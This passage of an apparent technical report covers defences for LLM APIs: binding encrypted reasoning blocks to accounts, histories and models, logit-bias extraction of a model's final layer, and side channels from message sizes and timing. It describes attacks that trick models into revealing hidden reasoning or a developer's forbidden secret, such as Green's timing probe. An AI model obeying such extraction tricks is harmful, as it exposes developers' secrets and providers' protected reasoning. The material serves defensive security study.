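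K₁ = HKDF(K, Encode(account, conversation, model, date)),

where K is the master key and K₁ encrypts the blocks from one context. The server does not have to store K₁. When a block comes back, the server takes the account, conversation and model from the current request and the date from the block's header, then calculates the key again. If the request comes from another account, the server gets a different key and the tag does not match.

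The Encode step has to keep the items apart. If it joined them directly, account "A1" with conversation "75" would give the same label as account "A17" with conversation "5". *Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths* (2026), which derives keys for a different purpose, avoids such collisions by writing each item's length before the item. The labels then become "2:A1 2:75" and "3:A17 1:5".

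Panfilov and colleagues would put the account and conversation identifiers in the associated data instead of deriving a key for each context. This is simpler and rejects the same replays. But derived keys also limit the damage if an attacker steals one, because it opens only the blocks from one context. This partly addresses Matthew Green's concern in Cryptography Engineering that everyone's reasoning depends on a single key, although an attacker who stole the master key could still derive all the others.

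Derived keys also make a harmful nonce repeat much less likely, because a repeat matters only under the same key. For a trillion blocks under one key with random 12-byte nonces, the chance of a repeat was about 1 in 160,000. If the provider spread those blocks evenly over a billion conversations, each with its own key, the chance that any of the keys would have a repeat would be about 1 in 160 trillion. If OpenAI's blocks are standard Fernet tokens, which have no field for associated data, key derivation would let the company bind each block to its conversation without changing the format.

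Including the date lets the server refuse blocks older than a certain age. It does not make them permanently unreadable, because the server can recalculate an old key while it still has the master key. To make them permanently unreadable, the provider would have to generate a new random master key for each period, say a month, and destroy it when that month's blocks expired.

### Adding the history

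The account, conversation and model do not determine what came before a block. To bind the block to its history, the server calculates a hash

h = Hash(developer's instructions, tool list, all messages before the block)

and uses it as the associated data:

(C, T) = Encrypt(K₁, N, h, P).

When the block comes back, the server calculates the key and the hash afresh from the current request. Calling these K′ and h′, its rule is to

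accept the block if and only if Tag(K′, N, h′, C) = T.

Messages after the block are not part of h, so the conversation can continue and the software can resend the same block each time.

Suppose Ana, whose account is A17, asks Opus 4.8 for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 in conversation C5 on 3 September. The server derives K₁ from the account, model, conversation and date, and hashes everything before the block, producing a hash that begins 9c41. Ana then asks for the least common multiple of the same numbers. Her software sends the original question, the block, the answer and the new question. The server gets K₁ and the same hash again, so the tag matches and the model can use its earlier reasoning.

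Next, Ana puts the block into conversation C6, which begins with a question about soup. The server derives a different key and rejects the block. If her software supplies the conversation's name, she can relabel C6 as C5, and the server will derive K₁. But the hash of the soup question begins 2be7, so the tag still does not match.

A conversation name is therefore weak protection in a stateless interface, unless the server issues the names and records what they refer to. The account name is stronger because the server gets it from the customer's login or API key. If Ben copies Ana's entire conversation into his own account, the hash still matches, but his account name changes the key. If Ana sends the entire conversation to Haiku 4.5, the model name changes the key.

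| Replay | Account binding | History binding | Model binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger puts a block from a published log into a new conversation | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it if the model is different |
| A stranger resends a whole published conversation | Stops it | No effect | Stops it if the model is different |
| A customer moves their own block to a new conversation | No effect | Stops it | Stops it if the model is different |
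| A customer sends their own whole conversation to a weaker model | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| An attacker plants a block in a session that someone else resumes | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it if the model is different |
| A customer continues their own conversation with the same model and asks for the trace | No effect | No effect | No effect |

History binding works against planted instructions because an attacker can only get an instruction into a block by giving it to a model, and the message containing it then becomes part of the block's history. If the attacker deletes that message to hide the instruction, the hash changes.

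It also stops a method described in Anthropic's support article, in which a user edited the conversation before a block and got Claude to print its reasoning. Anthropic gives that method as the reason for its own history check.

### A chain of blocks instead of a full history

Panfilov and colleagues warn that hashing the complete transcript would break features that customers rely on. In the paper's appendix they propose a lighter scheme, which binds each block to the account, the conversation and the reasoning in the previous block. If Rₙ is the trace in block n, the server calculates

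cₙ₊₁ = H(account ‖ conversation ‖ H(Rₙ ‖ s₂) ‖ s₁)

and puts the result in the associated data of the next block. H is a hash, and the symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The values s₁ and s₂ are salts, extra data mixed into the hash. If the provider keeps them secret, nobody can test guesses about the trace against the visible result.

Under this scheme, an attacker cannot use a single block taken from the middle of a session. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still replay an entire conversation in order, but argue that needing the full session makes the attack much harder. That may be true for a stranger who finds an isolated block, but someone collecting traces for distillation can get each one by asking a single question, and so already has the full session. The first block also has no earlier block to be checked against.

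The formula also leaves out the visible text, although the paper says that the chain binds the user's turns too. A provider that implemented it literally would let customers rewrite the messages around the blocks. The model name is missing as well, because the appendix's design is meant to let customers move a conversation to a cheaper model. But the paper's main text recommends rejecting any block from a different model version. Of the two approaches, only rejection would stop a customer from sending a complete Opus 4.8 conversation to Haiku 4.5.

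### What binding breaks

Anthropic began enforcing a history check with Claude Fable 5.1 in September, and its developer documentation shows how strict binding affects ordinary software. The check covers the developer's instructions, the list of tools and every earlier message. Many agents change one of these between requests for harmless reasons.

For example, an agent may put the current time in its instructions, which invalidates every block in the conversation as soon as the time changes. Another may add a reminder after each tool result and delete it before the next request to keep reminders from piling up. An image can also cause a failure if its web address returns a new picture. Anthropic advises developers to add to the history without changing what is already there. They can put new instructions in a message at the end, or mark a reminder as temporary so that it stays in the transcript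 but no longer reaches the model.

Branching a conversation causes less trouble than editing it. Suppose a user has asked five questions and goes back to reword the third. The blocks from the first two turns remain valid because their history has not changed. The software does not send the blocks from the old third, fourth and fifth turns, which belong to the abandoned branch. If it instead changed the third question and kept the later turns, their blocks would fail. Under a scheme that uses conversation names, the new branch would also have to inherit the old name.

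Each of Anthropic's blocks records the one before it, so removing a block from the middle invalidates all the later ones, but software can safely remove blocks from the start.

Compaction on the customer's computer is a harder case. Suppose the software summarises the first 40 turns of a conversation and keeps the last 10 word for word. The model produced the blocks in those 10 turns when the first 40 were still there in full, so the hashes no longer match. The software can remove the old blocks or start again from a summary of the whole conversation. Anthropic says starting from a summary works about as well as more elaborate methods for most tasks, but gives no figures.

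The server can avoid the problem by compacting the history itself, because it has the history from before and after the change. Since 14 September, Anthropic has offered a signed summary that a customer can place before recent turns without invalidating their reasoning. Such a summary needs the same restrictions as the blocks it replaces, as OpenAI's October flaw showed.

For compaction, Panfilov and colleagues propose a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many blocks into one. If b₁ to b₄ are the hashes of four blocks, the tree's root is

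root = H(H(b₁ ‖ b₂) ‖ H(b₃ ‖ b₄)).

When compaction removes the first two blocks, the provider keeps the root and the combined hash H(b₁ ‖ b₂). The customer's software sends blocks 3 and 4, and the server recalculates the root from these blocks and the combined hash, without needing the deleted blocks. If the result matches the stored root, blocks 3 and 4 are unchanged, adjacent and in the right order. The provider has to keep a few hashes for each session, typically 32 bytes each, so the interface is no longer completely stateless.

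Anthropic lets only the same model or a newer one use a reasoning block from Fable 5.1. If the customer switches to an older model, the server drops the block and processes the rest of the request instead of rejecting it outright. A model's age is an imperfect guide to its safeguards, however, because a new, cheap model might be easier to coax into repeating a trace than an older, expensive one. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has a stricter rule. The server drops its reasoning when the customer leaves Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, the restricted version of the same model, for any other model. Customers who move to Fable 5.2 can keep the reasoning from their earlier model.

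Account binding can disrupt companies that use several accounts. In February, OpenAI's organisation check caused errors for LiteLLM users whose requests went through different organisations. Anthropic avoids some of this by automatically linking accounts that belong to the same parent organisation. If a reasoning block comes from an unlinked account, the server drops it without an error, and the next response may be slower and use more tokens. A researcher who resumes a stranger's published run therefore loses its hidden reasoning, even if nobody has tampered with it.

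Providers must also decide what happens when the history does not match. By default, Anthropic returns an error, which helps developers notice a fault in their software. Developers can instead have the server drop the failing block and every reasoning block after it. This keeps an agent running, but the model may repeat work.

To limit the disruption, Anthropic at first enforced the history check only for accounts created on or after 31 August, where it saw the highest concentration of abuse. For older accounts using Fable 5.1, a block with an altered history still reaches the model unless the developer opts in to the check. This keeps existing software working, but it also lets attackers avoid the check by using older accounts. With Fable 5.2, the check applies to all accounts.

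### Revoking individual blocks

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that a provider could also revoke a block when it detects suspicious use, not only after finding the block in a public log. If the provider had derived a separate key for each conversation or account, it could refuse all blocks from one conversation or account by adding a single entry to its revocation list.

Even a quick response may come too late, because an attacker can decode a block with a single request. Revocation is more useful for blocks that an attacker has collected but not yet tried to decode. Account binding gives much of the same benefit automatically. Anthropic says binding makes it harder for distillers to move collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

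A provider would also need to prevent attackers from using revocation to break other users' sessions. If any suspicious request could revoke a block, a stranger could copy a block from someone's published log and submit it repeatedly until the provider revoked it. The provider should therefore check which account made the block before acting on suspicious requests from a different account.

### Detecting repeated submissions

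A server can check whether a block belongs in a conversation without knowing whether it has seen the block before. *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs* (2026) treats these as separate questions for a system in which people prove they are near a place. Under its binding rule, a proof accepted for one record must fail for every other. To stop someone from reusing a proof in a later session, the server issues a new random number for each session and requires the proof to include it.

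Panfilov and colleagues propose that a server never accept the same reasoning block twice, even within a session. This cannot work in a stateless interface, where ordinary software has to resend old blocks, as in the delayed flight example. To enforce the rule, the server would need to store the conversation or give the customer a new version of each block after every request.

Counting submissions would not reliably catch the July attack either. Decoding a Claude block could take just one request to Haiku 4.5, no more than an ordinary customer sends to ask a follow-up question. OpenAI's blocks took repeated attempts with GPT-5.6 Luna, so counting might have caught those. But binding can detect the suspicious change of model or history on the first attempt.

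Monitoring can still help find attackers who try many variations. Panfilov and colleagues recommend looking for accounts that rapidly submit the same block in unrelated sessions or cause an unusual number of decryption errors. The monitor would have to allow for retries after a lost connection and software that starts 20 agents from one saved conversation. In these cases the history before the block stays the same, so a monitor that compares histories would cause fewer false alarms than one that only counts blocks.

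This monitoring requires a record kept between requests. In August, OpenAI said its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers examined each interaction separately, although some serious risks show up only across several interactions. A provider could store hashes of blocks instead of their contents, but it would have to tell these customers that it keeps the hashes.

### Training models to refuse

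When a customer continues a genuine conversation with the same model, every binding check passes. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend training models to recognise and refuse requests to copy out hidden reasoning, even if the block is valid and the rest of the request looks innocent. They list this as future work.

The training has to cover every model that can receive a trace. GPT-4o produces no hidden reasoning, but it repeated GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden reasoning after compaction passed it the trace. Binding reduces this work, because a provider that lets only its best-protected models receive a trace has fewer models to train.

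Refusing too often would annoy legitimate users. A student may ask a model to explain how it reached an answer, and a programmer may ask it to copy a long document. The model has to help with both without repeating the hidden trace. Anthropic has a separate refusal category for attempts to extract reasoning. In September it resumed charging for refusals in that category that arrive before any output, because it had measured few false positives, though it did not publish the rate.

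Refusals reduce an attacker's success rate but do not guarantee secrecy. In *EchoCoT*'s tests, a prompt instruction not to reveal hidden reasoning cut the average success rate from 46.0 to 5.0 percent, but an adapted attack still succeeded 29.0 percent of the time on a DeepSeek model. Training may work better than a prompt instruction, as it seems to have done for GPT-6.2 Astra in combination with other safeguards.

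### Why the model must still read the trace

No form of binding can hide a trace from the model that continues from it, because the trace has to influence what the model generates next. If the trace records that one approach failed, the model can avoid that approach, and the customer may notice. Providers can make the exact text harder to get, but any trace worth sending back affects what the customer sees, which can reveal something about the trace's contents.

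A provider can avoid later extraction by discarding the reasoning trace after each turn, but the model then can't use that reasoning in the next turn. Panfilov and colleagues note that several providers support discarding traces, and that recent Qwen models offer it as an option. An attacker could still try to get the trace while the model is generating the answer.

Confidential computing does not remove this limit either. It uses special processors that keep a program's memory unreadable to whoever operates the machine and can prove to an outsider which program is running. This could protect traces and encryption keys from a dishonest data-centre employee, or from a cloud company hosting another company's model. But the attackers who recovered hidden reasoning were customers sending requests through the API. The program inside the protected hardware would still decrypt the trace, run the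 model and send the customer the answer, even if the answer repeated the trace.

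## How output scores revealed part of a model, and how that was fixed

Model parameters leaked through providers' APIs before hidden reasoning did. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted a whole layer of parameters from each of two OpenAI models for less than $20 in total. They combined two ordinary API features, one that returned scores for possible next tokens and one that let customers adjust those scores. Google and OpenAI restricted the combination in early 2024, so the original attack no longer works, but researchers have since found slower ways to get some of the same information.

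### How a model scores the next token

At each step, a language model calculates a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The final layer does this using the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. If h is the hidden state and W is the final layer's table of parameters, the list of scores is

z = Wh.

W has one row for each token and one column for each number in h. The length of h, written d here, is the model's hidden width. Providers often keep the width secret, partly because it gives a clue to the model's total size.

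The model then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

APIs that return scores usually return the log probability, log pᵢ. This equals zᵢ minus a number that is the same for every token, so the differences between tokens' scores don't change.

### Why the scores reveal the width

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of two. For a hidden state (a, b), its final layer gives "sun" the score a, "rain" b, "snow" a + b, and "wind" 2a − b. Three prompts produce these scores:

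| Prompt | Hidden state | sun | rain | snow | wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 5 | −5 |

For the first prompt, the probabilities are about 15, 5, 40 and 40 percent.

An outsider who sees only the scores can still notice that the third row is twice the second row minus the first. The row from a fourth prompt would also be a combination of the first two, because the hidden state has only two numbers. The rank of a table is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, the same as the hidden width, although each row has four scores.

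The same argument works for a real model. If Q is the table of scores from many prompts, with one column per prompt, and H is the table of their hidden states, then

Q = WH, so rank(Q) ≤ d.

With more than d prompts that are varied enough, the rank is normally exactly d. The method works because vocabularies are much larger than hidden widths. The Llama models that Carlini and colleagues cite have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

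Computers round numbers, so in practice no row is an exact combination of the others. Researchers therefore calculate singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction. In the toy example, these are about 9.97, 5.07 and 0. With rounding, the third would be tiny instead of zero, but the drop after the second would still reveal the width.

Carlini and colleagues showed this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. When they used fewer than 2,048 prompts, each one added a new direction, so they saw no drop in the singular values. The number of large singular values stopped growing at about 2,048, even when they used more prompts.

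### What the method can recover of the layer

The calculation that produces the singular values also produces the final layer, W, multiplied by an unknown d × d table, G.

The toy model shows why G stays unknown. If its developer doubled the first column of W and halved the first number in every hidden state, all the scores would stay the same. An outsider who saw only scores could not tell the changed model from the original, however many prompts they sent. Carlini and colleagues proved that this limit applies to common language model designs.

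For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, W contains about 410 million parameters. G contains about 17 million unknown numbers, so the attacker learns most of the layer's structure but not the exact parameters. If the whole model had 7 billion parameters, the final layer would contain about 6 percent of them. Nobody can run a model from that layer alone, and the method does not extend to the layer before it because the calculations between them are nonlinear.

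### How two features exposed the full list

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned raw scores for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also offered logit bias, which lets a customer raise or lower a token's score by a chosen amount, for example to stop the model from using a word.

The reported log probabilities included this bias, so a customer could push an unlikely token into the top five, read its value and correct for the known bias. Repeating this for other tokens and prompts would give the customer the table needed for the rank calculation. Each feature had a legitimate use, but together they let a customer recover values that the five-token limit was supposed to hide.

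Carlini and colleagues first checked the method on six open models. They recovered the width of five of them to within one. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because 11 directions were too weak to detect at the precision they used.

They then attacked five OpenAI models, with the company's permission:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
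|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

The paper's text makes the results sound slightly broader than its table does. Carlini and colleagues write that both attacks worked on all five models, but they note under the table that they did not extract the layer from the last three, to protect the parameters. They also estimate in the abstract that extracting the layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. That figure fits the instruct version, but the estimate for the 1106 chat version is four times as high.

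The typical error in a recovered parameter was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In the tests on open models, random parameters were off by about 0.02, roughly 30 to 40 times as much. To measure these errors, the researchers had to find the best G using the true parameters, which an attacker would not have.

### An independent estimate of the same model family

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found nearly the same method, which they describe in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In February 2024 they collected almost 6,000 lists of scores from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo (0125). The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

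They nevertheless guessed that the width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only make the width look larger. About 500 corrupted outputs would explain why the measured width was higher. The guess is reasonable, but it is much weaker evidence than the widths OpenAI confirmed for Carlini and colleagues. That confirmation does not show whether the guess is right, because the two teams tested different versions.

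Finlayson and colleagues put the cost at under $1,000, but this probably does not cover mapping the whole space of possible outputs. They estimate that mapping the whole space costs $2,724 when an API varies its answers at random, as OpenAI's did. Finding only the width is cheaper because it requires scores for far fewer tokens.

The two teams disagreed about whether providers should fix the leak. Finlayson and colleagues saw it partly as a useful way to check on providers. Each model's scores lie in a particular d-dimensional space, which can identify the model like a signature. If the scores change but the space does not, the provider may have changed its hidden instructions or retrained part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has probably retrained the final layer or switched models. A customer could also detect a company selling someone else's open model as its own.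 Finlayson and colleagues thought these benefits outweighed the harm to providers, since knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model.

### What Google and OpenAI changed

Carlini and colleagues had the idea in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, they write that they notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so it was not vulnerable.

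Both companies limited the use of logit bias together with log probabilities. A developer reported in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that OpenAI's logit bias still changed which token the model produced but no longer changed the reported log probabilities.

The change broke the developer's convenient way of sorting text into categories, which relied on adding 100 to the scores of a few tokens so that only they would appear among the top scores. In another thread, *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, someone who was classifying headlines wanted the log probabilities of labels such as "Arts" and "Sports". After the change, a developer could see a label's log probability only if the label was among the top tokens. Developers could still use logit bias to ban words, and could use the unaltered scores to judge a model's confidence in its answer.

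The change made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Even without log probabilities, an attacker can work out a token's score from how much bias it takes to make the model choose that token. Carlini and colleagues say their attack is ten times cheaper when log probabilities and bias are both available. Their query counts suggest a larger difference, since their best method without log probabilities took 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times the 0.25 needed with them.

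Removing logit bias would have stopped both attacks, but customers would have lost more. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would keep one of its main uses. They also proposed disguising the width by adding extra columns to W and random noise to the hidden state. In their test, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes a related defence that slightly alters the scores to spoil the rank estimate. Any such change has to be large enough to mislead an attacker but small enough not to worsen the model's answers.

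### Which scores customers can still get

By 2026, the available scores depended heavily on the model. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Gemini and several OpenAI models return values for the top 20 tokens. In July 2026, OpenAI still had a help page on setting logit bias from −100 to 100. But according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, support for its settings varies, particularly among newer reasoning models. Those models generally seem to accept neither logit bias nor requests for log probabilities.

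Google first expanded access to log probabilities and then seems to have reduced it. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced them on Google's Vertex AI service as a way to see how a model chose its words. Developers later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that previously working requests were failing with an error that the model did not support log probabilities. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. The error message includes no reason, so Google may have been protecting its models or having a technical problem.

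### What later research recovered

Researchers have continued to find information in the scores that remain available. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used a single API call to learn which number format a model used for its scores. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one. The format is a minor engineering detail, but OpenAI's 2024 change did not hide it, because the method does not use logit bias.

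Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, tried to find the width under much tighter limits. They assumed an API with no logit bias that returned only the log probability of the token the model produced. They used prompts that left the next token very uncertain and sampled each one many times, so that a wide range of tokens appeared. They then built a table from the tokens that many prompts shared and looked for the drop in its singular values.

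Across 32 open models, the method's width estimates were off by an average of 23 percent. An error of that size would turn a true width of 4,096 into an estimate of about 3,150 or 5,040. The estimates were within 10 percent for twelve models and exact for four of those. Some errors were above 50 percent, possibly because the researchers had not collected enough samples.

Ellis and colleagues needed a median of about 400 billion tokens per model. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000, compared with the $200 to $800 that Carlini and colleagues spent on each GPT-3.5 model. Ellis and colleagues estimate that their method costs 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 attack, but they compared it with a slower version of that attack than the one used against OpenAI. They did not test their method on any commercial API. Their result shows that hiding most scores does not completely hide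 the width, but few attackers would pay so much for a rough estimate of one number. The method cannot work on a model that returns no scores at all.

No one seems to have extended the 2024 method to a second layer of a commercial model. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) examines the layer before the last in theory and finds that the scores can show whether the information passes through a narrower stage on the way, which the singular values alone would not show. An attacker would learn something about the model's design, but not that layer's parameters.

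### What the fix could not take back

An attacker who had copied a model's final layer before March 2024 could still use it afterwards to get around part of the new restriction. In the toy model, anyone who knows the final layer needs only the scores for "sun" and "rain", because the "snow" score is their sum and the "wind" score is twice the "sun" score minus the "rain" score. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this shortcut reduces the number of API calls needed for a full list of scores from 20,000 to 800, if the API still reports log probabilities with the bias included. The shortcut also reduces the work required by the slower method that still worked after the fix.

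Full lists of scores are useful for distillation because they contain more information than the chosen token alone. They can also reveal a customer's hidden prompt, such as the instructions a company has given its chatbot. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs the prompt from these scores. The attack requires scores for only as many tokens as the model's hidden width, and the paper explains how to get them through an API with logit bias.

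Carlini and colleagues deleted the data they had extracted. But at least two teams found the method independently, so others may have used it before the fix without telling anyone. A provider cannot change a model's width the way a developer replaces a leaked password, because the width is part of the model's design. It could retrain the final layer, but an extracted copy would still describe the old version.

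The copied information loses most of its value when the provider retires the model, because nobody can query it any more. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, retired ada and babbage on 14 June 2024. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a list from outside OpenAI, gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the other three models that Carlini and colleagues attacked. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* gives 23 October for the model version that Finlayson and colleagues tested. None of these models was on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns on 18 November, which is consistent with OpenAI having already switched them off.

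If those dates are right, the three models stayed in use for about two and a half years after the fix, and any copied information about them could have been useful that whole time. It could be useful for longer if OpenAI reused one of their final layers in a newer model, but the company has not said whether it did.

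## What message sizes and response times reveal

Even if an API returns no scores, an observer may learn something about the contents of its messages from their length and timing, without decrypting them. This kind of leak, called a side channel, can expose users' private conversations as well as secrets in a model's hidden reasoning.

Encryption leaves the length visible because most modern ciphers turn each byte of text into one byte of ciphertext and add a fixed amount, such as the tag:

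size of ciphertext = size of plaintext + constant.

TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, normally hides what a message says but not how long it is. If a reply can only be "yes" or "no", an observer can tell which was sent because "yes" is one byte longer. Response time gives a similar clue, because longer text takes longer to generate.

### A secret that changes how long a model reasons

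Matthew Green replayed reasoning blocks and also tested whether their length could reveal a secret. In Cryptography Engineering, he describes an application whose instructions contain a secret and forbid the model to reveal it. A malicious user asks the model to do a simple calculation if a particular bit of the secret is 0 and a very long one if it is 1. The model gives the same visible answer either way, so it never states the secret, but it reasons for longer when the bit is 1.

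Green's secret was one byte, 10100011, and his slow calculation was a long checksum. He ran ten trials for each of the eight bits, 80 in total. His charts show that the 0s and 1s differed in both the size of the encrypted reasoning block and the response time.

More people can use the timing result than the block size, because anyone who uses a company's chatbot can time its replies. Only someone with API access can see the blocks or the count of reasoning tokens that OpenAI reports.

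Green hoped to extract the providers' own secret instructions this way. He found that GPT and Claude models have no such instructions when used through the API, although they readily made some up when he asked. He did not try the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, where the models do have them. His experiment therefore shows a risk to secrets that developers put into their own applications, but it does not show whether the providers' instructions are also at risk.

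### How repetition removes noise

Response times vary for many reasons, such as how busy the server is, so one measurement may mislead. An attacker can repeat the test and go with the majority. Suppose a single test reads a bit correctly 80 percent of the time (an assumed figure, not Green's). With nine tests, the majority is right if at least five of them are:

P = Σ (9 choose k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁹⁻ᵏ, for k = 5 to 9
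= 0.066 + 0.176 + 0.302 + 0.302 + 0.134 = 0.980.

The chance of reading all eight bits of a byte correctly rises from about 17 percent with one test per bit to 85 percent with nine and about 97 percent with fifteen, which requires 120 requests in total. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If the model always uses a shortcut for one of the calculations, repeating that test will produce the same error.

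Longer secrets take many more requests. A 20-character password stored as 160 bits would take 1,440 requests at nine per bit, and the attacker should still expect about three wrong bits. *Mirage* (2026), which deals with another timing leak, suggests that providers can look for such attacks by their unusual pattern of requests, which arises because each probe reveals only a few bits and secrets worth stealing contain far more.

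### Guessing an answer from the lengths of its words

An observer on the network, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi, has less control than Green's attacker. They see only encrypted traffic and can't choose the question. But most chatbots stream their answers, and if each token travels in its own message, the observer can subtract the fixed overhead from the message's size to get the token's length. The tokens in "I have an itchy rash." have lengths 1, 5, 3, 6, 5 and 1, counting the space before each word.

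Many sentences fit the same lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, calculated that a sentence with only two unknown nouns, of four and five letters, has nearly 800,000 grammatical solutions. They therefore trained a language model to guess the most likely text, using its guess for the previous sentence as context. They also trained it on sample answers from the target assistant, which tends to reuse phrases.

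Weiss and colleagues report accurately reconstructing 29 percent of the assistant's responses and inferring the topic of 55 percent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites slightly lower figures for the same work, 27 and 53 percent. The researchers found the leak in 11 services, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude, and suspected it in three more. They did not list Google's Bard or GitHub Copilot as vulnerable.

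### Recognising a topic in encrypted traffic

A government looking for people who ask about a banned subject may not need to read their messages. It could train a classifier to recognise the traffic that such questions produce. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested this at Microsoft on 28 models from many providers.

The researchers chose one target topic, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version 100 times to each model, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the sizes of the encrypted messages in every response and the time between them. They trained three kinds of classifier on this data and kept back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

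Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The researchers' main score is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. The best classifier's score ranged from 71.2 percent for Amazon's Nova Lite to almost 100 percent for Mistral Large. The paper's text puts 17 models above 98 percent, but its table shows only 12 above 98 and 17 above 97.

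McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected 100 percent precision while catching a fifth of the target conversations. For four of these models, projected precision fell to 10.5 percent when the classifier had to catch half of them. A single false alarm in 2,343 unrelated conversations would have exactly this effect:

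0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 / 2,343) = 0.105.

The test set probably contained about a fifth of the 11,716 Quora questions, or 2,343. A precision of 100 percent would then mean no false alarms in about 2,300 conversations, which is too few to predict how many false alarms would occur in 10,000. The researchers advise interpreting these projections conservatively.

The target questions were also very similar, since most asked in some form whether money laundering is illegal. The models' answers were probably similar too, which would make them easier to recognise than answers from a wide range of conversations about financial crime. On the other hand, the classifiers improved with more training data, and the researchers did not test conversations with several turns, which may leak more.

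### What padding, batching and delay can hide

Padding adds meaningless data to a message to disguise its length. Suppose a server sends an answer of 500 tokens, averaging four characters each, with every token in its own message, and each message adds 102 bytes of fixed data. The answer takes 500 × 106 = 53,000 bytes. If the server pads every token to 16 characters, the total is 500 × 118 = 59,000 bytes, or 11 percent more, and an observer can no longer tell a short token from a long one.

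The observer can still count 500 messages. To hide that number, the server could add dummy messages to bring every answer to 2,000, but each answer would then take 236,000 bytes, about four and a half times the original traffic. Disguising the length of the whole answer therefore adds much more traffic than disguising each token.

Random padding is easier to add but hides less. If the server adds between 0 and 15 bytes to each token at random, the additions largely average out over 500 tokens. An observer who subtracts the average can still estimate the length of the 2,000-character text to within about 5 percent.

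Batching puts several tokens into one message, so an observer sees only their combined length and fewer time gaps. The user sees the text appear in jumps instead of word by word. A server can also inject dummy messages at random moments. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three measures on GPT-4o mini, a model on which they worked unusually badly:

| Measure | Classifier's score before | Score after | Main cost |
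|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Dummy messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Batching removed most of the risk for the majority of the models tested. But Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about 4.4 tokens per message, and the classifiers still scored 99 percent on them.

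Random delays hide differences in response time, but an attacker can reduce their effect, as with other noise, by repeating a request and averaging the times. Suppose a secret makes a reply take 10 seconds longer, and the server adds a random delay of up to 20 seconds. Averaging nine replies reduces the typical error from about 6 seconds to 2, which is small enough to detect the 10-second difference. The delay also makes customers wait 10 seconds longer on average.

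A delay works better if the provider knows which difference to hide. Servers often save calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. The second reply then starts sooner, so an attacker can find out whether someone else recently sent a particular text. *Mirage* proposes reusing the saved calculations but delaying the reply so that the server appears to have started from scratch. The provider still saves computing power, but the customer no longer gets a faster reply.

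### Which measures providers adopted

Cloudflare, which runs models for other companies' applications, added random padding in March 2024 after the work by Weiss and colleagues. McDonald and Bar Or notified the 28 models' providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never answered.

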